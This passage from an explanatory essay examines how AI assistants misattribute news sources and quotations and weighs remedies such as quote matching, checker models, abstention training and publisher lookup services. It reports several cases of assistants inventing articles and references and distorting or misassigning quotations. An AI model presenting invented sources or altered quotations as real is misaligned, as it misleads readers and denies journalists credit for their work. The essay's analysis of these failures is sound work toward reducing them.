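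Answering from memory is the hardest case. Under a strict ban on unchecked attributions, an assistant without search couldn't tell a student that *Nature* published Watson and Crick's paper on DNA in 1953. That would be a loss, because the attribution is correct and appears many times in models' training data. The "otherwise" in the first rule allows such an attribution if the assistant says it hasn't looked anything up.

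If every sentence carried that disclosure, readers would soon ignore it. One notice at the start of the answer would be enough for well-known attributions. For obscure ones, the assistant should also leave out headlines, dates, quotations and links, because it is most likely to invent these details and they make an invention convincing. But a model may misjudge what it knows. Mobini and colleagues found that, at a given effort setting, GPT-5.5's references were no more reliable when its reasoning summaries were more cautious. The notice should therefore depend on whether the software searched, not on how confident the model appears.

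### Matching quotations to the page

The simplest technical remedy enforces the second rule. The software keeps the text of each page it fetches. Before displaying an answer, it checks that every quoted passage appears on the page the answer cites. If the words aren't there, the assistant removes the quotation marks and paraphrases the passage, or leaves it out.

This would have caught the "drastic pay reductions" that Perplexity attributed to the Unite union's leader. But fewer than 5% of the EBU's answers had significant quotation errors, and matching wouldn't have fixed all of those, because some attributed the right words to the wrong speaker. ChatGPT, for example, attributed the phrase "balanced and fair" to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, when the page it cited correctly attributed it to a minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. A program that checked only whether the phrase was on the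 page would have missed the error.

Matching can also fail because of punctuation. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said of US tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do," and several outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT turned this into the quotation "stupid trade war". Software that ignores quotation marks when it compares texts would find that phrase in the outlets' reports, although only "stupid" was Trudeau's word.

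The check takes very little computing time, but its main drawback is that it rejects some genuine quotations. An English translation of a German politician's words won't match the German page, so the assistant would have to paraphrase the quotation or label it as a translation. The check would also remove all quotations from publishers that block the assistant, because it would have no text to compare them with.

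### Checking support before display

A paraphrase needs a more flexible check. A second model can read the cited page and judge whether it supports the claim and whether the answer credits the right person or organization. Checking the credit is essential, because a checker that looked only for the claim about forest fires would have found it on ZDF's page and missed that the claim was Barnes's. The checker must also rely only on the page. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in true facts about celebrities that weren't in a text, and a checker that did the same would approve unsupported claims.

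Checkers miss some false attributions and reject some correct ones, and the harm from these mistakes depends heavily on how accurate the original answers are. Suppose a checker catches 80% of false attributions but also rejects 10% of correct ones (both rates are made up). The table shows what happens to 1,000 attributions.

| | 10% false to begin with | 1% false to begin with |
|---|---|---|
| False attributions removed | 80 | 8 |
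| False attributions still displayed | 20 | 2 |
| Correct attributions lost | 90 | 99 |
| Share of displayed attributions that are false | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Correct attributions lost for each false one removed | 1.1 | 12.4 |

The checker cuts the error rate by about three-quarters in both cases. But as models improve, it removes many more correct attributions for each error it prevents. So a developer with a fairly accurate assistant shouldn't delete everything the checker rejects. The developer could send those attributions for a second, slower check, or keep the link and tell the reader that the assistant couldn't confirm that the page supports the claim.

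Losing credit harms journalists and publishers, even if an AI company pays them. Wührl and colleagues note that a blanket licence can pay for content without identifying who contributed what, but that writers can establish themselves as experts only if readers see their names on their work.

Checking also makes readers wait, because assistants usually display an answer as the model writes it but must hold back each claim until its check is finished. Checking several claims at once shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. The wait seems worthwhile for a medical recommendation or an accusation of a crime, but harder to justify for a football score.

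### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train models to decline questions they can't answer reliably. In OpenAI's comparison of two models on short factual questions, the newer one declined about half of them and gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, with only two fewer right answers. The models differed in other ways too, so abstention may not explain the whole improvement, but the trade-off looks very favourable.

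A model that often abstains can still give unreliable answers. Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to give a reference, yet it invented about a fifth of those it gave. More reasoning led GPT-5.5 to invent fewer references but used more computation.

A developer could reduce refusals by training models to withhold only the attribution when they don't know the source. If someone asks whether the pool will be open in August, an assistant with good evidence should answer even if it can't identify the newspaper that reported it. If they ask which newspaper broke the story, the assistant should decline to name one unless it knows. Training that treats the whole answer as right or wrong can't teach this distinction. The grader would have to score the fact and the source separately, and penalize a wrong source but not a missing one that the assistant admits to. It would also have to reward correct sources,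 so that assistants don't learn to avoid naming them altogether.

### Correction and confirmation

Publishers hold the best evidence of what they published. When ChatGPT cited articles supposedly on RTP's website, RTP's online team could confirm that they had never existed. Such checks usually happen after someone has read the false answer. A publisher could offer a lookup service with the headline, date and web address of everything it has published, and assistants could consult it before displaying a citation. Crossref already provides similar information about scientific papers.

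Such a service wouldn't need to reveal the articles themselves, so it could suit publishers that block AI companies. It would catch invented articles but not distorted summaries. Deleted articles would have to stay on the list, or the service would report them as invented. A paper as small as the *Courier* might need a shared service run by a trade association.

Complaints are still necessary for errors that get past these checks, but they can be slow, as a Munich publisher found with Google. Fixing future answers also doesn't help people who saw the earlier ones. OpenAI's 2025 rules require a model to acknowledge and correct a significant error, but in practice this helps only while the conversation continues.

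An AI company could do more than a newspaper to correct a false answer, because it often has a record of who received it. A newspaper has to print a correction and hope that the right readers see it, whereas an assistant could add one to the original conversation and notify the user. The company would have to search users' private chats to find those conversations, so it should automate the search, look only for the false claim, and exclude users who have opted to keep their history private.
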